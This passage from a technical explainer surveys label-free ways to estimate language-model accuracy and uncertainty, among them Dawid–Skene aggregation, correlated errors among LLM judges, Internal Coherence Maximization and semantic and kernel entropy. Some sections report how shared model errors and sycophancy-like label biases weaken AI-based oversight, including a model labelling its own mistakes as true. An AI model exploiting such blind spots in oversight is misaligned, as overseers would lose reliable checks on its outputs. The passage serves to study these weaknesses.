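Dawid and Skene published a general version in 1979, for any number of labels and annotators. It gives each annotator a table of error rates, such as how often the annotator says "late" when the correct label is "lost". The program starts with a guess at the correct labels, usually the majority vote, and uses it to estimate these tables and how common each label is. It then uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each label k for each message:

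p(k | votes) ∝ p(k) × p(vote 1 | k) × p(vote 2 | k) × …

The program repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. Suppose the classifiers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 vote "late", "lost" and "lost". The score for "late" is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054, and the score for "lost" is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The majority label, "lost", therefore has a probability of only 0.056 / (0.054 + 0.056) ≈ 0.51.

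The votes can't show which label is which. If the program swaps "lost" and "late" among the correct labels and adjusts the error tables to match, every pattern of votes is as probable as before. In the example, accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same three agreements as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. With four labels, 24 solutions fit the votes equally well. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the sensible one, but this assumes that most annotators are better than chance.

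*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to rank models when judge models only pick the better of two outputs. The method estimates each model's quality and each judge's reliability together, giving more weight to reliable judges. Its rankings agreed better with human preferences than rankings that treated all judges alike.

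Dawid and Skene's method still assumes that annotators make independent errors given the correct label. Hard messages break this assumption because many annotators mislabel them.

### How often models make the same mistake

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this overlap may occur because certain wrong options are tempting to anyone, but whatever the cause, it distorts accuracy estimates based on agreement between models.

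More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

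The researchers' measure of agreement, CAPA, uses the probabilities that two models give to each option, so two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. A CAPA of zero means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

Newer models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, close to the 0.5 between the first two classifiers in the three-classifier example, so that example is realistic. For three judges with 92% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.56, the agreement formula gives an estimated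 accuracy of about 97%, so the estimated error rate is less than half the true one.

Shared errors also reduce the value of a large panel. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, their average error rate is only as precise as one from this many independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, so some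 of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Even with access to the correct labels, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

The overlap can be larger still in specialized fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. High confidence doesn't rule out a shared error. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed six of 46 difficult science questions. They were usually confident when they gave the same wrong answer, though the sample is very small.

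Choosing models of different strength may help. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. But the small models were much less accurate, and a majority vote of the three leading models alone was more accurate (93.3%) than a majority vote of a mixed panel of eleven (91.5%).

The company could also treat a stronger model's answers as if they were labels. Kim and colleagues found that this overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because the stronger model marks a shared mistake as correct. This method also understates the accuracy of any model better than the one supplying the labels, because it marks that model's correct answers as wrong when the label is wrong. A few human labels can correct for this kind of bias.

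### Internal Coherence Maximization

A single model can also propose labels for a whole dataset. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for labels that predict one another. They designed it to produce training data, but if the labels are right, the share of outputs labeled "true" is also an estimate of accuracy. The score for a set of labels D is

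U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

To compute P(D), the program shows the model all the examples and all but one of their labels, and records the log-probability the model gives to the missing label. It repeats this for every example and adds up the results. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one arithmetic problem that are both labeled "true". The weight α is usually 50. At that weight, halving the probability of one label lowers the score by about 35, while a contradiction lowers it by at most 2.

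The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step the program picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions directly, since the small penalty wouldn't remove them all. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes still keeps the change, which helps it escape a poor early set of labels, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

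Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels. These models were 77.0% accurate at checking mathematical solutions and 90.9% accurate at recognizing common misconceptions, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% for models trained on ground-truth labels. At choosing the more helpful and harmless response, they reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on human annotators' labels. The search also worked fairly well when all the initial labels were wrong. The words "true" and "false" already have meanings for the model, which probably helps the search avoid the swapped solution that fits equally well in Dawid and Skene's method.

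According to the theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), such methods work when the model's existing probabilities are close to the process that generated the data. The model learned those probabilities from its training text, so the labels it produces depend on human knowledge, but not on ground-truth labels for this dataset.

The method therefore can't find a standard that the model wouldn't apply without being told to. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. Without the check for contradictions, the search on the helpfulness task almost always gave every example the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the rest. If the model makes the same error consistently, the resulting wrong labels could also score well, and if the same model wrote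 the outputs, it may label its own mistakes as true.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a method that takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy, along with several other label-free methods. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten points. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods' labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

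The methods also struggled when one class was much more common than the other, which matters for a company whose outputs are mostly right. On a set of computer commands that was 99% safe, none of the methods that learned from that set had an AUROC above 0.75 at detecting malicious commands. A classifier trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers detected these failures because they had held back the correct labels, whereas a company without labels would get an estimate that looked just as plausible as an accurate one.

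## Why do classification measures fail on free text?

Measures for fixed labels need a probability for every possible answer, and free text has too many possible answers to list. The entropy formula that Lin and colleagues give for text sums over every possible response, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of 20 tokens. In practice, a program has to draw a few samples or use the probabilities of the one text it has, and either approach can give misleading results.

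### Wording splits the vote

Suppose a program asks a model ten times for the capital of France. Four samples read "Paris", three "It's Paris", two "The capital is Paris" and one "Lyon". If the program counts each string as a separate answer, the vote share is 0.4 and the entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28

If a person merges the three ways of saying Paris, the vote share rises to 0.9 and the entropy falls to 0.33. The earlier samples about Australia's capital had an entropy of 0.80, with three wrong answers out of ten. If we count each distinct string as a separate answer, the Paris samples look less certain than the Australia samples, although only one Paris sample is wrong.

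Sequence probabilities have the same problem. If the model's probabilities match these samples, it has a 0.9 chance of answering Paris, but its most likely wording has a probability of only 0.4. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris" get different token-level scores even though they state the same fact.

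Splitting harms the ranking only if it affects some questions more than others, for example because a model answers some with a single word and others with sentences.

Counting shared words doesn't solve this. Jaccard similarity, one of the measures Lin and colleagues tested, divides the number of words two answers share by the total number of distinct words in the two answers. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Lyon" share three of five words, so their similarity is 0.6. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" share one of four, so theirs is 0.25, even though they agree and the first pair doesn't. A program therefore has to compare meanings, usually with another language model.

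### Probability shrinks with length

If a model gives every token a probability of 0.95, a text of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and a text of 200 tokens has a probability of about 0.00004. The longer text is about 10,000 times less likely, although the model gave every token the same probability.

Voting over strings is useless for text this long. If every possible letter had a probability of about 0.00004, the chance of any match among ten samples would be below 0.2%. The vote share would nearly always be 0.1 and the entropy 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10), whether the letters were good or bad.

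The usual remedy is length normalization, which averages the log-probabilities of the L tokens:

normalized probability = p(s | x)^(1/L)

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it gives 0.95 for both texts. The result is no longer the probability of drawing that text, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) notes, so a program can't use it as a probability when calculating entropy.

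Length normalization also tends to overcorrect, because it assumes that tokens are equally predictable throughout a text. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that log-probabilities rise steadily toward the end of a response, probably because the model has more preceding text to base its predictions on. Suppose the first 20 tokens have a probability of 0.90 each and all later ones 0.97. A 20-token text then gets a normalized probability of 0.90 and a 200-token text gets 0.96, so the longer text now scores higher only because it is longer.

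*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured this by fitting straight lines to uncertainty scores against output length. The table gives the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B, in rescaled units. A positive slope means the score rises with length. The raw score is the negative log-probability of the whole text, and mean token entropy averages the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the text.

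| Task | Raw score | Length-normalized score | Mean token entropy | Output quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | 0.445 | −0.076 | −0.113 | −0.027 |
| News summaries | 0.142 | −0.261 | −0.283 | 0.062 |
| School mathematics | 0.418 | −0.109 | −0.098 | −0.277 |

Normalization removes most of the dependence on length for translation and mathematics, but for summaries it replaces a weak dependence with a stronger one in the opposite direction.

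Their correction, UNCERTAINTY-LINE, subtracts the uncertainty that one would expect from the length alone:

corrected uncertainty = u − (αL + β)

Here u is the original score, and α and β come from a line fitted to outputs of the same kind. Suppose the line is 0.05L + 0.2. A 20-token output with a raw score of 2.0 has an expected score of 1.2, so its corrected score is 0.8. A 200-token output with a raw score of 9.0 has an expected score of 10.2, so its corrected score is −1.2. The longer output is therefore less uncertain for its length, even though its raw score is higher.

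Fitting this line requires no ground-truth labels, and the line is enough for translation, where quality hardly depends on length. In mathematics, longer solutions are more often wrong, so removing every effect of length would discard useful evidence. For mathematics and summaries, Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and subtract that prediction too. A long solution then keeps some extra uncertainty, but fitting the second line requires outputs of known quality.

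On translation, the correction raised the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) by an average of 0.09 for the raw score, 0.05 for the length-normalized score and 0.08 for mean token entropy, with quality measured by the automatic metric COMET. Mean token entropy was usually the best score after correction, and its PRR rose from 0.44 to 0.58 on Llama's translations from Czech. In mathematics, the correction raised the length-normalized score's PRR by 0.09 but didn't improve the raw score's. For summaries, the gains were between 0.01 and 0.03. Length normalization alone was sometimes enough. On Llama's translations from Finnish, the correction raised the raw score's PRR from 0.19 to 0.47, but the length-normalized score already had a PRR of 0.52 without it.

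The second line matters most for models that reason at length. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) used the number of generated tokens as the uncertainty score for three reasoning models and got an average AUROC of 0.686, close to that of much more elaborate methods. Among outputs of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.524. The relationship between length and errors also changes between tasks. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 on one set of mathematics problems, but 0.079 to 0.220 lower on questions from outside that set. A company would therefore need to refit both lines when the kind of output it evaluates changes.

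### A few tokens carry the fact

Suppose the parcel company's model writes a 50-token reply. The delivery date is one token with a probability of 0.10, and the other 49 tokens each have a probability of 0.99. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.95. A reply in which all 50 tokens have a probability of 0.94 scores slightly lower, even though its date has a much higher probability.

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, give the example of a model asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume, which answers "density of an object". Only "density" answers the question. They estimated each token's relevance by deleting it and using a second model to measure how much the meaning changed. In answers from a 13-billion-parameter model, most tokens had low relevance, and together these tokens accounted for most of the measured uncertainty.

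Their method divides each relevance by the total, so that the weights w add up to one, and uses them in place of a plain average:

weighted uncertainty = −(w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + … + w_L ln p_L)

If the date in the parcel reply has a weight of 0.5 and the other tokens share the rest, the weighted geometric mean is 0.31 instead of 0.95.

The measured benefit is much smaller than this example suggests. Across four models and two sets of short questions, the raw score had an average AUROC of 0.675. Length normalization lowered it to 0.644, and weighting raised it to 0.678, mostly recovering what normalization had lost. Weighting might help even less with a long letter, because deleting one word from 200 hardly changes the meaning.

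Hoche and colleagues get their weights from a small model trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. These weights raised the average AUROC of mean token entropy from 0.640 to 0.678 over 18 combinations of models and datasets. The AUROC rose from 0.669 to 0.769 on trivia questions but fell from 0.738 to 0.699 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

A program could also look only at the least probable token. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that reads the model's internal state at that token, so that function words the model is confident about don't obscure the signal. Checking that token would find the doubtful date in the parcel reply. But unusual phrasing can also make a token improbable. In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, the token with very high uncertainty is "of".

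### Long answers can be partly right

A biography may contain 19 true statements and one false one. A grader who accepts only flawless texts would reject it, while one who scores texts by their share of true statements would give it 0.95.

A confidence of 0.95 is therefore ambiguous for a long text. It could be the chance that every statement is true or the expected share of true statements. If each of 20 statements has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If a company sent such letters, nearly two thirds of them would contain at least one mistake. Counting true statements, on the other hand, treats all mistakes equally, even though a wrong refund costs the company more than a wrong greeting.

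Comparing whole texts doesn't work well either, even if the program can recognize paraphrases. Suppose ten sampled letters agree on 19 points but each promises a different refund. Grouping them by meaning puts each letter in its own group and gives an entropy of 2.30, the same as if they had no points in common. A similarity score based on the share of matching points would be 0.95 for every pair, which hides the disagreement about the refund.

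The staff also can't tell from a score for the whole letter which sentence to check. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by splitting long texts into sentences or claims and scoring each one.

### Several answers can be good

When several wordings are equally good, the model has to split its probability among them. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) uses the example of the German sentence "Ich werde anfangen", which translates equally well as "I will begin" or "I will start". If both translations are equally common in the training data, the model minimizes its training error by giving "begin" and "start" a probability of 0.5 each. After ten independent choices of this kind, a faultless translation has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about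 0.001.

Classification measures fail on free text because a language model's token probabilities must add up to one, so when "begin" and "start" fit equally well, they can't both score close to 1. Dinh and Niehues add a second output layer that scores each token separately between 0 and 1, which lets both score high. They train it on ordinary text, with the actual next token as a positive example and ten other tokens as negative ones. They never use tokens with high probability under the original model as negatives, because these may be valid alternatives.

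On English–German translations by the seven-billion-parameter model Tower, the new layer's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with an automatic quality score, compared with 0.15 for ordinary probabilities. The layer did better than ordinary probabilities in all 15 tests of this kind. It scores a text by multiplying the scores of its tokens, so part of the gain may come from token scores close to 1, which make the product shrink less as the text gets longer.

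An older method that needs no training reached 0.41 on the same translations. When several tokens stand out, it adds their probabilities, which gives 1.0 for "begin" and "start". It would also give 1.0 if a model were split evenly between "Canberra" and "Sydney", so it seems better suited to translation than to factual questions.

Good answers can also differ in meaning. Lin and colleagues mention the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. In 2023, both 2017 and 2018 were acceptable answers, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. If half the samples give 2017 and half give 2018, the entropy is 0.69 even after merging paraphrases, although no sample is wrong. Good letters of apology can differ even more, since one might offer a refund and another a replacement.

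### Short answers and long texts

Length matters little when answers are short. The study of multimodal models found that length normalization changed results only slightly and inconsistently on short answers to questions about images. It recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalized ones for long answers. Short answers are also less likely to be partly correct, because most make a single claim.

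Wording and the uneven importance of tokens affect even short answers, but how much depends on the form of the answers. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) asked three models with seven or eight billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets. They drew ten samples per question and measured how many agreed with the model's greedy answer. Agreement between strings had an average AUROC of 0.791, and agreement in meaning had 0.793. Treating paraphrases as different answers did almost no harm here, probably because most answers were bare names, which leave little room for paraphrase.

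In the same experiment, Gabriel and Wang calculated the entropy at the first token of the greedy answer, after skipping punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". This had an AUROC of 0.820, slightly better than comparing the meanings of ten samples, and it required generating only one answer. But if the model wrote "The capital is Paris", this method would probably measure the entropy at "The", which reflects uncertainty about how to phrase the answer.

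In long texts, all five problems occur together. A letter can vary in wording and content, any particular letter has a tiny probability, and its facts are scattered among hundreds of tokens. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) examined 19 uncertainty measures and found that those designed for short answers can be adapted to long texts with extra steps but are less effective there.

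## How can short answers be compared by meaning?

To compare short answers by meaning, a program can group sampled answers that mean the same thing, then measure how the model's probability is spread across the groups. Most later methods start from this measure, called semantic entropy.

### Semantic entropy step by step

Suppose a customer asks where a parcel went missing. The program samples five answers and records the length-normalized probability of each.

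| Sample | Normalized probability | Group |
|---|---|---|
| the Leeds depot | 0.50 | Leeds |
| our warehouse in Leeds | 0.30 | Leeds |
| the depot at Leeds | 0.40 | Leeds |
| the Hull depot | 0.20 | Hull |
| our Hull warehouse | 0.10 | Hull |

The program groups answers by entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The program puts the question in front of each answer, because "the Leeds depot" isn't a complete claim on its own, and uses a language model to check whether each answer entails the other. Two answers go in the same group only if both entailments hold. Entailment in one direction isn't enough, since "the Leeds depot" entails "somewhere in England" but doesn't mean the same thing.

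If A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A should mean the same as C. The program therefore compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. In this example it compares five pairs instead of all ten.

Next, it adds up the probabilities in each group C and divides by the total for all the samples:

P(C) = (sum of p(s | x) over samples s in C) / (sum of p(s | x) over all samples)

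The Leeds group gets 1.20 / 1.50 = 0.8 and the Hull group gets 0.2. The division is necessary because length-normalized probabilities can add up to more than one, as they do here. The last step is the usual entropy formula, applied to groups:

semantic entropy = −(P(C₁) ln P(C₁) + P(C₂) ln P(C₂) + …)

This gives 0.50. If the program had treated the five wordings as five different answers, the entropy would have been 1.49.

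When a service returns only text, a discrete version of the method replaces P(C) with the share of samples in each group. The shares here are 3/5 and 2/5, so the entropy is 0.67.

### The original experiments

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) and tested it on OPT, a set of open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions, which the models answered from memory, and about 8,000 questions about a supplied passage. A much smaller model, DeBERTa, tested for entailment between answers. The researchers manually checked its decisions on 300 generated answers and found them 92.7% accurate on the trivia questions and 95.5% accurate on the passage questions.

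For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia and 0.77 on the passages. When the model got a trivia question wrong, its ten samples had 3.9 different meanings on average, compared with 1.9 when it got the question right. Counting the meanings gave AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.66. The best sampling temperature on trivia was 0.5, because lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones made the answers less accurate.

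*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, revised the 2023 formula. The 2023 formula averaged the negative log-probabilities of the groups, so a rare group counted as much as a common one. For two groups with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, that average is 0.92. The 2024 formula, given above, weights each group's negative log-probability by the group's probability.

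The second experiment covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, including biology and arithmetic. The models answered in full sentences, and GPT-3.5 tested for entailment. Average AUROCs over the 30 combinations were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with sampled answers and marked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
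| Classifier trained on internal states | 0.687 |

The discrete version performed about as well as the full one. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation of a protein and sometimes a neighboring one. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the entropy is zero, and Farquhar acknowledged in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method won't catch such mistakes.

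Grouping answers by meaning improved AUROC by 0.10 in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment but made almost no difference in Gabriel and Wang's, where the answers were just names. This is probably because Farquhar and colleagues asked for complete sentences.

### Answers that are compatible but not equivalent

Suppose a language model gives three answers to the question of when the Titanic sank, "1912", "April 1912" and "15 April 1912". All three are correct. The full date entails the month, and the month entails the year, but not the other way round. If answers are grouped only when each entails the other, these three fall into separate groups, and the entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, the same as for three contradictory years.

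In the *Nature* experiment, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. Semantic entropy wrongly flagged the correct answer as a confabulation, while entropy over wordings did not.

In a separate test on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule that treated two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule would fix the Titanic case by putting the three dates in one group, with an entropy of zero.

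However, the looser rule can make the result depend on the order of the samples. For example, "1912" is compatible with both "15 April 1912" and "3 May 1912", but the two full dates contradict each other. If "1912" comes first, both full dates match it, and the entropy is zero. If "15 April 1912" comes first, "1912" joins it and "3 May 1912" starts a new group, so the entropy is 0.64. Unlike sameness of meaning, compatibility isn't transitive, so no grouping of these three answers is fully satisfactory.

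### Measuring degrees of similarity

Two methods avoid the problem by measuring how similar the answers are. The first, kernel language entropy (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, *Kernel Language Entropy*, 2024), uses the same entailment tests to give each pair of samples a weight. The tests run in both directions, and each direction adds 1 if the first answer entails the second, 0 if it contradicts the second, and 0.5 otherwise. Paraphrases get a weight of 2, contradictory answers get 0, and "1912" and "April 1912" get 1.5.

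The program then calculates how heat would spread through this network if it started at one answer and flowed faster along stronger links:

K = e^(−t(D − W))

W is the matrix of link weights, and D is a diagonal matrix with the total weight of each answer's links. The time t is 0.3 by default. Each entry of K is the amount of heat that passes from one answer to another. The program rescales K so that its diagonal adds up to one, finds its eigenvalues λ, which then also add up to one, and takes their entropy:

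kernel language entropy = −(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + … + λₙ ln λₙ)

For the Titanic dates, the eigenvalues are 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17, and the entropy is 0.88. For three contradictory dates, no heat flows, each eigenvalue is 1/3, and the entropy is 1.10. Nikitin and colleagues also prove that, for any grouping, some choice of K gives exactly its semantic entropy, so their measure generalizes semantic entropy.

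The second method needs neither groups nor eigenvalues. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, compare every answer with every other and combine the similarities f directly:

score = −(1/n) × Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ) / τ)

For each answer aᵢ, the program adds the exponentials of its similarities to all n samples, including itself, and takes the logarithm. The exponential gives close matches more influence than distant ones, so a single strange answer has less effect than it would on a plain average. The scale τ is 1 by default and hardly affects the results. The score is usually negative, but only the ranking matters. A program with access to token probabilities can weight each answer by its probability instead of by 1/n.

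The similarity f can come from an entailment model or from sentence embeddings, but Nguyen and colleagues mainly use ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that two answers share in the same order, doubles its length, and divides by the total number of words in both. "April 1912" and "15 April 1912" share two words and have five in total, so their similarity is 4/5.

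The table applies the three measures to sets of three equally probable answers. Higher numbers mean more uncertainty.

| Three samples | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy | Pairwise word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912, 1912, 1912 | 0 | 0.73 | −2.10 |
| 1912, April 1912, 15 April 1912 | 1.10 | 0.88 | −1.89 |
| 15 April 1912, 16 April 1912, 17 April 1912 | 1.10 | 1.10 | −1.89 |
| 1912, 1913, 1914 | 1.10 | 1.10 | −1.55 |

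Only kernel language entropy separates the compatible dates in the second row from the conflicting ones in the third. Word overlap gives both rows the same score because the conflicting dates share a month and a year. However, kernel language entropy gives three identical answers a score of 0.73 instead of zero. This matters less with more samples, since ten identical answers score 0.15 out of a maximum of 2.30.

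### How much graded similarity helps

Nikitin and colleagues ran 12 models on the five kinds of question in the *Nature* experiment. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average AUROC was 0.79 with kernel language entropy and 0.70 with semantic entropy. For Falcon 40B Instruct, the averages were 0.79 and 0.75. Kernel language entropy had a clear advantage for models trained to follow instructions and a marginal one for other models.

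Part of this gain may come from a weak entailment test. Farquhar and colleagues used the same Llama model with the same prompt, and their semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 for every size of model. They tested entailment with GPT-3.5, whereas Nikitin and colleagues used the much smaller DeBERTa. If DeBERTa often fails to detect that two sentences mean the same thing, semantic entropy puts them in separate groups, while the kernel still links them fairly strongly. The two experiments also used different models to grade the answers, so the comparison isn't exact. P(True) did better than semantic entropy on four of the five datasets for this Llama model, the opposite of the average result in *Nature*.

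The gain also seems to require long answers. When Nguyen and colleagues asked six models to answer as briefly as possible, the version of kernel language entropy that works without token probabilities never had a higher AUROC than discrete semantic entropy. Its area under the accuracy-rejection curve was higher for two models, but only by 0.01. Nikitin and colleagues had suggested that their method would help more with longer, more nuanced answers.

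The paper's own pairwise score had an AUROC 0.01 to 0.04 higher than discrete semantic entropy for all six models. Using token probabilities added at most another 0.01. The pairwise score's advantage was greatest for text summaries. Longer outputs tend to fall into more groups, and discrete semantic entropy gives the same score whenever all ten samples are in separate groups. On summaries by the small model Phi-3-mini, the pairwise score had a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 0.64, compared with 0.37 for discrete semantic entropy.

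The score may be inflated because Nguyen and colleagues also used word overlap to decide which answers were correct, so a correct answer with unusual wording would look both uncertain and wrong. This can't explain the whole gain on summaries, though. The figures of 0.64 and 0.37 use a quality measure based on embeddings, and when the researchers took f from an entailment model, the PRR was still 0.57.

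### Grouping by embedding

An entailment model requires extra computation and does not explain its decisions. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a sentence encoder, which turns each answer into a vector so that similar answers are close together. The method encodes the question with each answer because "London" alone could mean many things.

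It then tries dividing the vectors into two groups, three groups and so on. Each group has a medoid, which is the actual answer closest to the others in the group, so a person can read it to see what the group is about. The program rejects any division that has a loose group, meaning one whose answers are too far from the medoid on average. It compares the remaining divisions with the Davies–Bouldin index, where lower is better:

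DB = (1/K) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (Sᵢ + Sⱼ) / Mᵢⱼ

K is the number of groups, Sᵢ is the spread within group i, and Mᵢⱼ is the distance between groups i and j. The index is low when groups are tight and far apart. The program stops adding groups once the index improves only slightly. The rest works as in semantic entropy:

embedding semantic entropy = −(P(C₁) ln P(C₁) + P(C₂) ln P(C₂) + …)

The only other difference is that P(C) comes from the full sequence probabilities, without length normalization.

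Raveendran and colleagues tested four models on the same five kinds of question, with ten samples each. Their method had the best or equal best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations, but its average AUROC was only 0.791, compared with 0.786 for semantic entropy and 0.766 for kernel language entropy. The gain of 0.005 over semantic entropy is small relative to the reported uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.04 in each result. They also used labeled answers to choose two thresholds for every combination of model and dataset, which alone could explain the difference. Without labels, a company would have to guess the thresholds or borrow them from another task.

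The method's main advantage is that it gets about the same accuracy with less computation. For ten answers, it encodes each one once, while two-way entailment can require up to 90 tests. One flaw in the design is that the search starts at two groups, and the program uses a single group only if all the vectors are practically identical. Ten paraphrases of "the Leeds depot" could therefore be split into two groups and get an entropy above zero.

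### Scoring one answer instead of the whole spread

All the entropies so far give one score per question, but the user usually sees a single answer. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, score that answer by multiplying two quantities:

CoCoA = u_info × u_cons

u_cons = (1/M) × ((1 − g₁) + (1 − g₂) + … + (1 − g_M))

The first factor, u_info, is an uncertainty score for the answer alone, such as its negative log-probability. The second is the answer's average dissimilarity to M samples, where gᵢ is its similarity to sample i on a scale from 0 to 1. A small model trained to rate sentence similarity computes each gᵢ.

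For the five answers about the missing parcel, this example assumes a similarity of 0.9 between two answers that name the same city and 0.3 between two that name different cities. "The Leeds depot" has a normalized probability of 0.50, so its u_info is −ln 0.50 = 0.69. Its similarities to the five samples, including itself, are 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, so u_cons is 0.32 and the product of u_info and u_cons is 0.22. For "the Hull depot", u_info is 1.61, u_cons is 0.44 and the product is 0.71. Semantic entropy would give both answers the same score, 0.50.

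Vashurin and colleagues tested the method on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table gives PRRs averaged over the three. Perplexity here is the length-normalized uncertainty of the one answer, and the last row gives the PRR for perplexity multiplied by u_cons.

| Method | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over wordings, length-normalized | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
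| Semantic entropy | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| CoCoA with perplexity | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

Perplexity did better than semantic entropy on every task for every model, even though it needs no extra samples or second model. Grouping answers by meaning also didn't improve on the entropy over wordings. Vashurin and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that answers with the same meaning can have very different probabilities, so adding up their probabilities introduces noise. The second is that averaging over all the samples measures uncertainty about the question, while the test is whether one particular answer is good.

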